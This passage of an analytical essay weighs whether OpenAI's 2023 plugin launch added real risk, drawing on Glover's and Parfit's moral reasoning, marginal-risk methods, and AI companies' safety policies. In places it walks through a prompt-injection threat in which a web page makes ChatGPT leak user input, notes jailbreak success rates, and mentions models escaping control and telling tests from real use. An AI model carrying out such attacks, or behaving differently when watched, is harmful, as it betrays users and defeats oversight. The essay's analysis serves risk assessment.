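The list of warnings is long partly because the project is so popular that hundreds of researchers will examine it, and somebody can fix the flaws they report. The exposed copies are stronger evidence of danger, because their owners had left their agents open to attack.

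OpenClaw soon became linked to the official route. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that on 15 February Steinberger agreed to join OpenAI, and Altman wrote that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. The same day, Willison (2026) quoted the founder of ai.com, who was promising a secure version for people with no technical skills. Willison thought it looked like vaporware, since all anyone could do was reserve a name. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports that firms' private agents often borrow ideas from projects like OpenClaw or start from a direct copy of their code. A weakness in a home-made project can then end up in an official product.

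## Does it matter morally that others had already done it?

The earlier third-party frameworks partly excuse OpenAI, but less than they would excuse an outsider. It is hard to condemn an act for causing a harm that would have happened anyway. But the best-known third-party agents ran on models that OpenAI was selling, and OpenAI could have changed the terms of sale.

The excuse is much older than language models. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but adds, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover points out that the same reasoning would excuse working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody is always willing to take those jobs.

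Glover distinguishes the claim that my act makes too small a difference to count from the claim that it makes no difference because the same thing will happen without me. Both are relevant to plugins, since the sceptics thought the launch was mostly redundant but conceded that it made things slightly easier.

Calling an act redundant also implies that its effects would have happened anyway, not just that others have done the same kind of thing. A burglar can't excuse a burglary by pointing out that somebody robbed the house next door last week. The earlier crime would help his case only if it meant that this house would have lost the same things anyway.

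### A hundred bandits and ten thousand beans

Glover's example of small differences goes like this:

1. A hundred armed and hungry bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed villagers are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl, so each has plainly harmed somebody.
2. A week later, the bandits plan another raid, but some of them have begun to doubt that it is right.
3. One of them has a solution. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and the pleasure of eating a single bean is too slight to notice.
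4. The bandits go back, tie up the villagers, and each take one bean from every bowl.
5. Each bandit again leaves with a hundred beans, and the villagers again have no lunch. But no bandit has done any villager a noticeable harm.

Glover concludes that unnoticeable effects count. If they didn't, the new method would be harmless, even though the villagers end up just as hungry. Under his principle of divisibility, if a hundred similar acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit has therefore caused a hundredth of the loss of each of a hundred lunches, or one lunch in total.

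The principle applies only to harms that come in degrees. Someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage might lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, and more heaters mean a longer blackout. A vote is different, because it changes nothing unless it decides the election.

Each new user of AI agents adds a little to the total number of accidents, even if many people already use them. But if a model needs only one connection to escape human control, and others have already given it one, another connection adds little to the risk. So "others had already done it" is a better excuse for risking an escape than for adding to the accidents.

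OpenAI's contribution was also much larger than that of someone who posted a short script like Willison's, because the company was preparing to offer tools to all its paying subscribers. The person who posted the script could claim to have made only a tiny difference, but OpenAI's defenders have to argue that the launch was redundant.

### Two gunmen and a full water cart

Derek Parfit (1984) discusses this kind of reasoning in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics." He thought it mattered whether an act was redundant. In one of his cases, a hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four others are already willing to go, and you could save ten people somewhere else instead. Parfit concludes that you should save the ten, because the miners will be saved without you. If you joined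 the four, you could claim a fifth of the rescue, or 20 lives, but the same miners would live and the ten would die.

The same reasoning is harder to accept about harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly, so he proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act alone harms no one.

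Parfit then had to define who belongs to the set. He counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is the two gunmen. This excludes the film star Fred Astaire, who isn't a murderer even though the man would have lived if Astaire and both gunmen had all acted differently.

Four years later, Parfit changed his mind. In a rough draft titled *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He was now defending consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. If neither gunman could have saved the man by holding fire, neither act was wrong as far as its actual effects go, though the two of them together acted wrongly.

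Another of his examples makes this easier to accept. A thousand people each have a pint of water, and a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert. If everyone pours their pint into a cart, the men will share the water equally. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, perhaps too little to notice, but everyone should still pour because the small benefits add up. Suppose the cart is already full when you arrive. Your pint would only make another pint spill down a drain, so you have no reason to add it. By the same logic, if a harm is already complete and your act adds nothing to it, the act's effects don't make it wrong.

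Parfit still blamed the gunmen, because he thought that blame depends on what people have reason to believe, and a man who shoots without knowing about the other gunman believes he is killing someone. If the two agreed to shoot, the agreement had its own effect, because each man made the other's shot more likely. And if there is a slight chance that enough others will hold back, holding back is the better choice whenever it requires no sacrifice, because it can't make things worse and might make them better.

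This reply seems right, but anyone who uses it needs good reason to believe that the harm is complete without them. Bjorn Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, notes that Parfit's original view rested mainly on intuitions about cases like the gunmen, where several acts are each enough to cause the harm. A reader who doesn't share those intuitions can reject the view and still object to the plugin launch because, unlike pouring water into a full cart, it put tools in front of people who had none.

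### Would someone else have taken the job?

People choosing careers often know this problem as replaceability. If a weapons laboratory can easily fill a post, a scientist's decision to accept or refuse it may make almost no difference to the world's supply of weapons.

A common response is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thought this was no help, drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. To be fair to the scientist, we have to describe his act fully, including the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. If every qualified biologist accepted such a job under that condition, the result would be the same as for the scientist alone, because the laboratory fills its posts either way.

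Glover had more hope for side effects. A scientist who turns down the job because he cares about its results will probably look for useful research instead, while the other applicants may not care what they work on. Refusing on principle can also make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to keep up a lie for years, which may damage his honesty elsewhere.

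But Glover admitted that side effects don't always settle the matter. He imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work. In that case, the good effects of taking the job might outweigh the bad.

Many people will object that the scientist should have no part in such work, whatever anyone else does. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world, but not through him. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a hard case that tests the principle. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, but they offer to free nineteen if a visiting foreigner shoots one. Williams thought it was not obvious that the foreigner should accept. Glover replied that refusing to do wrong ourselves may harm other people, and in this case nineteen people who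 could have been freed would die. He also thought the principle relies on a doubtful difference between doing harm and knowingly allowing it.

Both sides tend to talk as though a replacement were certain and identical. In practice, it's a matter of degree. If *r* is the chance that somebody else takes the job, and *s* is the share of the harm that person would do, then the part of the harm that a refusal prevents is

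1 − *r* × *s*

If *r* is 90% and *s* is 80%, both invented figures, refusing prevents 28% of the harm on average, which is a lot when somebody else would very probably take the job. Refusing also prevents a year's harm if the replacement starts a year later.

For the plugin launch, *s* was low if the replacement was home-made software, because most ChatGPT subscribers would never have installed it. It was higher if the replacement was a rival's official product, such as Bing Chat.

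### OpenAI had supplied the baseline

Glover's scientist did nothing to produce the other applicants for his job. Suppose instead that he had trained them all and charged them to use his equipment. He could still say that someone else would do the work if he refused, but the obvious reply would be that he should stop helping them.

OpenAI was closer to this second position. AutoGPT, BabyAGI and Willison's short program all ran on its API, although people could connect other companies' models to tools too. Mowshowitz's baseline was developers' access to GPT-4, and OpenAI decided who got it.

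A simple table shows why this matters. Take the 500 skilled fraudsters from the earlier invented example, and suppose that either the API or the plugins would give them everything they need:

| | No plugins | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| **No API** | 0 fraudsters with tools | 500 |
| **API** | 500 | 500 |

Launching plugins adds no fraudsters if the API is already open, but opening the API would also have added none if plugins had come first. Someone who judges each decision separately could therefore excuse both, even though together they gave 500 fraudsters their tools. This is like the case of the two gunmen, except that the same actor made both decisions.

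In another of Parfit's cases, a poisoner tricks a man into drinking something that will kill him painfully within minutes. A bystander then saves another person's life in a way that unavoidably kills the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit thinks that the bystander does nothing wrong, because the man was about to die anyway, and that the poisoner is the real murderer. But if the same person had done both, he could not cite the poison in his defense without admitting that he gave it. The poison might explain why his later act did no extra harm, but he would still be answerable for the poisoning.

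The comparison with poisoning is meant only to show what the excuse implies. Selling access to a language model is not like poisoning someone, and the API had large benefits. But if the API made plugins harmless by comparison, any danger came from the API, and OpenAI's defenders have to defend that instead. They could argue that its benefits to customers outweighed the harm, or that OpenAI could watch for abuse and close accounts. They could also argue that a rival would soon have sold something as good, which is the weapons scientist's excuse again. These may be good arguments, but they need their own evidence.

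OpenAI also had reason to expect that customers would give its models tools, because it had built WebGPT itself and the ReAct experiments had worked on one of its models. If blame depends on what people have reason to believe, as Parfit thought, OpenAI could not excuse itself by saying it was surprised.

OpenAI could not change the fact that the API was already open on 23 March, but it was still choosing to keep it open. Parfit wrote that when he asks what he should do, what other people do is "part of the circumstances". What he is about to do is not, because he can still decide against it. The company had at least four options, since it could keep the API as it was or restrict it, and in either case it could launch plugins or not. The sceptics compared only the two in which the API stayed as it was.

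OpenAI could have restricted what developers connected to GPT-4 more easily than what they connected to its older models. Businesses had built products on the older models, and cutting them off would have hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. Developers' access to GPT-4 was nine days old and still had a waiting list, so restrictions would have disrupted far fewer products.

The excuse is also stronger for people who had no control over OpenAI's API. Harrison Chase could not close it, so he could reasonably take its availability as given when he released LangChain. So could an OpenAI employee who worked on plugins and had no say over the API, but the company as a whole could not, because it controlled the API.

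### Models that nobody can withdraw

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and its maker cannot take back the copies. If open-weight models in March 2023 had been as good at using tools as OpenAI's, OpenAI could have shut its API and determined users would have lost little. The sceptics would then have had a baseline that OpenAI could not change.

When plugins launched, no open model was close to the best closed ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight models, and it lists only one from before the launch, Meta's LLaMA, from February 2023. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, was the first open model to approach the best closed ones, later that year.

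A programmer could still have put LLaMA in a ReAct loop, but it probably would not have worked well. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights, and ReAct did badly on a Google model of about that size until Yao and colleagues trained the model. Someone with LLaMA's weights could have trained it similarly. So a skilled team might have built a useful agent without OpenAI, but it would have taken much more than the "slightly more effort" in Mowshowitz's argument.

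By late 2026, open-weight models were much closer to closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identified when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

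The gap depends on what the test measures and whether its questions are public. On a different general index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch's Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts two other models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, but only four to six on public ones.

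So a company that releases an agent in December 2026 can sometimes point to a baseline it has no power to change. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can do the same work, withholding the agent won't keep that ability from anyone with the skill and hardware to run Kimi. If the new agent is better than any open-weight model, the company can't use this excuse yet, and it is responsible for at least the months before one catches up. It also has to use the lag for the specific ability in question. A company that excused a new hacking tool with the three-month lag in general ability would be relying on a replacement that might not exist for another three or four months.

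An open-weight model and a closed one may not be equally dangerous, even if they are equally capable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. No company can impose new limits on copies that people have already downloaded. A closed product with working safeguards may therefore give little extra help to a criminal who already has such a model, but it can still cause accidents for millions of people who would never have downloaded one.

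An open-weight model also becomes a fixed baseline only after someone releases it. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, but it could have kept them private. If Moonshot now planned to launch an agent built on Kimi, cancelling the launch would not take the model away from anyone. That would be a good reason not to expect much from cancelling it, but Moonshot would still be responsible for having published the weights.

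## How should added risk be measured when the point of comparison keeps moving?

Developers should measure added risk twice, once against what people could use the day before a release and once against what they could use on a fixed date some years earlier. The first comparison shows what a single release changes, but every release in a long series can look small by that measure while the total risk grows several times over. The choice of comparison has practical consequences because OpenAI and Anthropic now let themselves consider competitors' releases when deciding how careful to be.

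### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out a method for measuring the marginal risk of open-weight models. (Sayash Kapoor also led the later comparison of agents in different scaffolds.) They based it on threat modelling, which security engineers use to plan for attacks, and it has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
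2. Describe the risk that exists without the new model.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk to this.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers applied the steps to two threats and reached different results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop users had long made such images, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 with older techniques. But people could tune open models to depict a particular person, non-experts could then use the result easily, and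 victims had already been harmed.

"It was already possible" was true of both threats, but it was a good defence only for the first.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. They considered those studies insufficient to show that open models had added risk, but did not call them wrong.

A finding of low marginal risk can also go out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people little more access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 2025 several companies were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

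### ChatGPT's browser, step by step

Here are the same steps for ChatGPT's browser in March 2023, taking prompt injection as the threat:

1. An attacker uses a web page to make ChatGPT leak what the user has typed. This takes almost no money, only a page that the browser is likely to open.
2. Users of Bing Chat and people running home-made agents with a page fetcher already faced this threat. Nobody had counted incidents, so the size of the existing risk is a guess.
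3. Ordinary browsers block malicious code, but an instruction in plain English isn't code. Home-made agents had whatever protection their authors had thought of, which was often none.
4. The browser added no new ability. Thanks to OpenAI's restrictions, it was probably safer per person than a home-made fetcher. The added risk came from new users, and in March there were few of them.
5. OpenAI could repair the browser for everyone or switch it off, but it had no cure for prompt injection, and there still isn't one. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, wrote in a November update that such attacks were succeeding less often, but that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.
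6. The estimate assumes that attackers would not bother with a small group of testers, and that the browser would work alone.

Under the six steps, the added risk in March 2023 is small, mainly because OpenAI had given so few people access. The sceptics also judged it small, but for a different reason. Their reasoning would still have led to that answer on 12 May, when every Plus subscriber could turn on browsing, but the six steps would not have.

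The assumption that the browser would work alone also fails once other tools are available. Rehberger's attack that May needed two plugins, and an assessor who reviewed each one separately could have approved both.

The answer is different for another threat. A fraudster could already research a victim with a search engine, so the browser saved a few minutes. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people who discuss "cybersecurity risk" often group together threats that need separate analysis.

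Their method has limits, some of which they list. It covers deliberate misuse, so an assessor would have to adapt it for accidents. It can't find risks that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release something.

Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with either the status quo or a hypothetical alternative, such as a more restricted release. An assessor could therefore compare plugins with the situation the day before launch, with a launch of browsing alone, or with a world in which OpenAI had never let developers connect GPT-4 to anything. All three comparisons are legitimate, but each measures a different added risk.

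### How governments and researchers have used the idea

A 2023 executive order required the US Department of Commerce to report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. It centers on marginal risk, which NTIA defines as "risks that are unique to the deployment" of powerful open-weight models, relative to other existing technologies, including closed models.

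NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government to keep monitoring and not to restrict weights for now. That suits a moving baseline, because the government can change its policy when the comparison changes.

The definition is less helpful. Taken strictly, "unique" would exclude any harm that comes only from greater reach. Closed models are also part of the baseline, so the marginal risk of an open model falls whenever closed models become more dangerous. A regulator who tracked only marginal risk would see an improvement even though overall risk had risen.

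Over 100 experts guide the *International AI Safety Report* on behalf of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, but its findings support both sides. Its November 2025 update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, which favours comparing models with each other. If anyone can soon download a similar model, an assessor who ignores this will exaggerate the risk a closed release adds.

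Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that systematic data on the frequency and severity of harms remain limited for most AI risks. Marginal risk is the difference between two quantities, so it is harder to estimate than either one. If the existing risk is between 50 and 150 incidents a year, and the risk after a release is between 60 and 170, the release could have prevented up to 90 incidents a year or caused up to 120.

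*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, but points out that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against such a baseline. Even a good comparison on release day can't rule out later harm, because people can modify an open model and remove its protections. The paper proposes agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a new comparison. For ChatGPT's browser, an obvious trigger would have been the arrival of plugins that could read email.

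### Ten small increases

Suppose the chance of some serious incident is 1% a year, and a new release raises it by a tenth, to 1.1%. The developer calls the increase small, which is fair. The next developer starts from 1.1% and also adds a tenth. After *n* such releases, the original risk has grown by a factor of

1.1<sup>*n*</sup>

| Releases so far | Increase over the release before | Total risk, compared with the start |
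|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 times |
| 3 | 10% | 1.33 times |
| 5 | 10% | 1.61 times |
| 8 | 10% | 2.14 times |
| 10 | 10% | 2.59 times |

Ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, raising the yearly chance of an incident from 1% to 2.6%. A rule that permits any increase of up to 10% per release would allow all ten, but one that capped the total at 1.5 times the original risk would block the fifth.

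The risks from real releases don't necessarily compound like this. Ten chatbots that write equally good scam emails don't multiply the number of scams by 2.6, because one would have been enough for most scammers. Defences also improve, and if defenders cut the risk by about 9% after each release, it stays where it started. But an assessor who compares each release only with the one before can't tell whether the risk is compounding, levelling off or being offset by better defences.

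For example, each step in OpenAI's progress from a read-only browser in 2023 to dots in 2026 looks smaller when compared with the step before it than with the original browser.

### When each developer cites the other

Now take two companies, A and B, that have each built a similar risky agent. The numbers are invented units of harm:

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | 100 |
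| A releases | 100 | 110 |

If A and B are both going to release their agents, each can truthfully report that its own release adds a marginal risk of only 10. The two reports add up to 20, but the total harm is 110, so neither company accounts for the other 90.

One method assigns 100 units of added risk to the first company to release and 10 to the second. This works badly if they launch in the same week, or if each defends its plans by pointing to a launch it expects from the other. Another method, which game theorists call the Shapley value, averages each company's added risk over the two possible release orders and gives each 55. No regulator has good enough figures to do this for real products, but the example shows that 10 is far below a fair share.

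AI companies already talk somewhat like A and B. Semafor reported in 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single AI company could slow down unless regulators stepped in. Each may be right about their own company's position, but each company is part of the competition the other's head describes.

### When a fixed limit backfires

Defenders of marginal comparisons can reasonably reply that an absolute threshold can block a harmless step while the larger risk continues. Suppose a regulator caps total risk at 1.5 times its original level when ten products have already raised it to 2.6 times that level. A carefully designed eleventh product couldn't launch even if it added almost no risk, while the ten that exceeded the cap would stay on sale.

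A limit that binds only one company can increase the harm. Suppose a careful company has a million customers and 0.1% of them have an accident each year, while its rival's rate is 0.3%. If the careful company withdraws its product and every customer moves to the rival, accidents rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a year. Withdrawing the product prevents accidents only if fewer than one in three customers move, so the reply depends on how many would move, which its defenders rarely try to measure.

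The argument that customers would otherwise move to a worse rival is much stronger against one company limiting itself than against a limit that covers every company. Under a shared limit, the rival would have to meet the same standard.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for capabilities that could cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Stolen emails are far less harmful than that, so the policy would not have required special safeguards for plugins in 2023. Its reasoning is still close to the sceptics'.

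In a section called "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers what it would do if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards achieve. OpenAI says it could then adjust the safeguards it requires, but only if it can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred" and meets these conditions:

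- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this.

The last condition prevents the simplest kind of circular justification, because if A and B both followed it, neither could use the other to justify becoming the less careful of the two. But a third company with no such rule could still lead both to reduce their level of care to just above its own. The condition about overall risk has the accumulation problem, because each change in a series could fall short of "meaningful".

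The conditions also have a loophole. OpenAI's internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' products, among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards are good enough for a launch. OpenAI does not repeat the duty to tell the public for these decisions.

Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Ten models in a row would each be compared with those same tools, so small increases from one model to the next would add up. OpenAI measures a model's danger against a fixed date, but can weaken its response because of what competitors have done since.

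The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks (Fortune, 2025). The critics were reacting to the summary in OpenAI's announcement, which said "we may adjust our requirements" before listing the conditions. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained more broadly that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves the required level of assurance so vague. This vagueness also weakens the promise to stay more careful than a competitor, since outsiders would struggle to compare two vague standards.

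### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, from 2023, had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer quoted the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

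Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor quoted an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

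This is the argument about customers moving to a worse rival, applied to a whole industry. It could be right, but Anthropic also wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" and that it looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic gave up a commitment because of what competitors might do, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor has released something dangerous before relaxing its safeguards.

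In exchange, Anthropic agreed to some disclosure requirements. It defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the "risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies partly on that argument while risk across the industry is high, it must publish how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. It kept these rules in the July 2026 version.

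The promise to report absolute risk is useful because readers won't see a small marginal figure by itself. The word "unavoidably" is more doubtful. It fits open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but a competitor can still choose not to release its next closed model.

Anthropic kept a weaker promise to delay. It applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can speed up research dramatically and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic also promised that if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, it will match their protections, delaying if necessary. Both promises are sensible, but neither covers a close race in which one company is careless. The old promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in that case, and it is also where outsiders most wanted to know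 what Anthropic would do.

Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies decide which safety arguments are good enough for all the leading developers. That would largely stop developers, including Anthropic, from using careless competitors as an excuse.

### What the European code allows

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets an absolute test, under which a company may proceed only if the serious, large-scale risks from its own model are acceptable, with a margin for error. The company chooses and justifies its own criteria, which leaves much room for argument, but the test makes no exception for cases where a competitor has released a model carelessly.

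Other models do matter in two places. A company doesn't have to follow the code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But this baseline moves quickly. The best open-weight model was about three months behind on general ability in December 2026, so the rules could stop applying to a closed model within months of its launch.

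The code also reduces some duties, such as giving outside evaluators access, for a model that is about as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The newer model can still qualify if it has "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in risk. Each model could therefore serve as the reference for a slightly stronger one, but every new reference model must itself have passed the absolute test. The company must also know the reference model well enough to assess it fully. This rules out most competitors' closed models, so the circular case is much harder to make.

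Samwald and colleagues differ more from the sceptics of 2023 on tools and users than either company's policy does. They list a model's access to tools and its number of users as possible sources of risk, so a company can't ignore a browser just because programmers already had one. They also expect companies to consider other software that people may build the model into, as far as companies can reasonably foresee it. A company selling API access today would therefore have to count a future framework like LangChain as part of its model's risk.

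## Did the official launch change what others went on to build?

The launch sped up some work and gave other companies a format to copy, but it probably didn't change the direction they were already taking. Programmers were turning language models into agents before March 2023, and outside developers built the most ambitious agents of that spring. It isn't obvious that speeding this up was bad, because some people who worried about AI thought it safer to connect models to tools while they were weak than to wait until they were strong.

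A launch can give people a reason to build things they would otherwise have built later or not at all. The sceptics left out this effect when they compared the launch with a world that would have stayed as it was on 23 March.

### Zapier's head start

The clearest evidence comes from Asplund's interview *Mike Knoop, co-founder of Zapier, on Zapier's LLM-powered future*. Knoop turned to language models in the summer of 2022, and the ReAct paper excited him. He and his colleagues tried giving models access to Zapier's thousands of actions, but Gmail's API alone took up 10,000 tokens, more than any off-the-shelf model could process that November. They added another language model in between to turn a plain-English instruction into a proper request, and Zapier cut the reply to 350 tokens or fewer.

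OpenAI then approached Zapier about plugins. Zapier already had a prototype, which it decided to turn into an interface for ChatGPT and for anyone else who wanted to give a model tools. Knoop said that ChatGPT "helped us accelerate our plans", though he didn't say by how much. So Zapier would probably have released something later anyway.

Zapier's interface was public by 16 March, when LangChain announced its connection to it and thanked Knoop for his help. That was a week before OpenAI launched plugins, but if Knoop is right, Zapier released the interface when it did partly because OpenAI was preparing them. In that case, the interface is weaker evidence for the sceptics' view that plugins added little, because plugins were part of the reason it was already available on 23 March.

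This is one executive's account of one company, and he had reason to speak well of a new partner. His account also doesn't affect the older parts of the baseline, such as LangChain's search tools.

Zapier later restricted access. According to *(NLA) Natural Language Actions with AI API by Zapier* (Tessalone, 2023), from 17 November 2023 only approved partners could offer the replacement service to their own users, though developers could still use it privately.

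### A format for other models

When OpenAI announced plugins, it wrote that it expected open standards to emerge for connecting applications to AI, and that it was working on an early attempt at one. Two months later, Microsoft (2023) adopted OpenAI's format for its own assistants, so that developers could write one plugin for ChatGPT, Bing and Microsoft's business software. The launch's effect on Microsoft is well documented, because Microsoft named the standard it was adopting. But Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so its choice is weak evidence of what independent rivals would have done.

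LangChain's developers also responded. LangChain's documentation page *ChatGPT plugin* explains how to use OpenAI's retrieval plugin, which searches a user's own files, from inside a LangChain program. This was a useful addition to a long list of tools, but it hardly changed the project's direction.

The official launch changed what developers built more than it changed what people did. On the first day, Willison (2023), in *23rd March 2023*, guessed that plugins could "obsolete—or launch—a thousand startups". The launch did lead developers to make many plugins, but most found few users.

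*AI Safety Newsletter #1*, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on AI risk, warned that other models could use the infrastructure built for plugins, including models with worse safeguards than GPT-4. Its example was GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. People did get plugins working with Claude, which showed that other models could use them, but the newsletter gave no example of a dangerous model doing so.

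### Did OpenAI put pressure on Anthropic?

About a week after the launch, Anthropic gave its own model access to Zapier. The Center for AI Safety wrote that it "seems likely" that OpenAI's decision had put pressure on Anthropic to do so.

Anthropic's move is documented, but the reason for it is conjecture. The newsletter's evidence is the timing, which fits other explanations equally well. Developers had been able to request access to Zapier's interface for two weeks, and Knoop told Asplund that any product could use it to offer the same experience as ChatGPT. Anthropic may have acted because of OpenAI, because Zapier had made it easy, or because customers were asking. Only Anthropic's internal plans from that March could show which.

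Knoop expected other companies to see what ChatGPT could do and ask how to plug it in themselves. He had a commercial interest in that prediction, since he was selling the means to do it, but he was also well placed to know who was asking.

### Would open-source agents have taken the same course?

If OpenAI had cancelled plugins, other companies would still have had reason to be interested in giving chatbots tools. Knoop described tool use as what "the whole industry was racing towards", and Microsoft and Google had already started connecting their chatbots to search. The money at stake was also public knowledge. The Center for AI Safety summarised an estimate that giving chatbots tools would raise the share of jobs potentially exposed to them from 14% to 46%.

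The history of third-party frameworks also suggests that no single launch was essential. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), made this point in July 2023. He noted that tools like LangChain and AutoGPT had caught on before they really worked, and that several people seemed to have developed them independently.

Outsiders got ahead of OpenAI on agents that make their own plans. AutoGPT had been writing its own task lists since the spring of 2023. According to Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*, Altman said that November that the company was comfortable with clear, direct actions but not with anything that involved high-level planning.

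Open-source programmers could not have matched OpenAI's partnerships or its paying audience. The plugin launch may also have helped make AutoGPT famous, since Richards posted his demo a week later, when many people were excited about connecting ChatGPT to other software, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Cancelling plugins would probably have delayed some of these connections by weeks or months and kept agents away from ordinary customers for longer, without stopping anyone from building agents.

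### The agent overhang

There is an argument that delaying the development of agents isn't good for safety, because it can create an overhang, meaning capability that existing models could show with little further work but that nobody has drawn out. If nobody builds agents until the underlying models are extremely capable, the first person to do so could turn a harmless question-answerer into a dangerous agent almost overnight.

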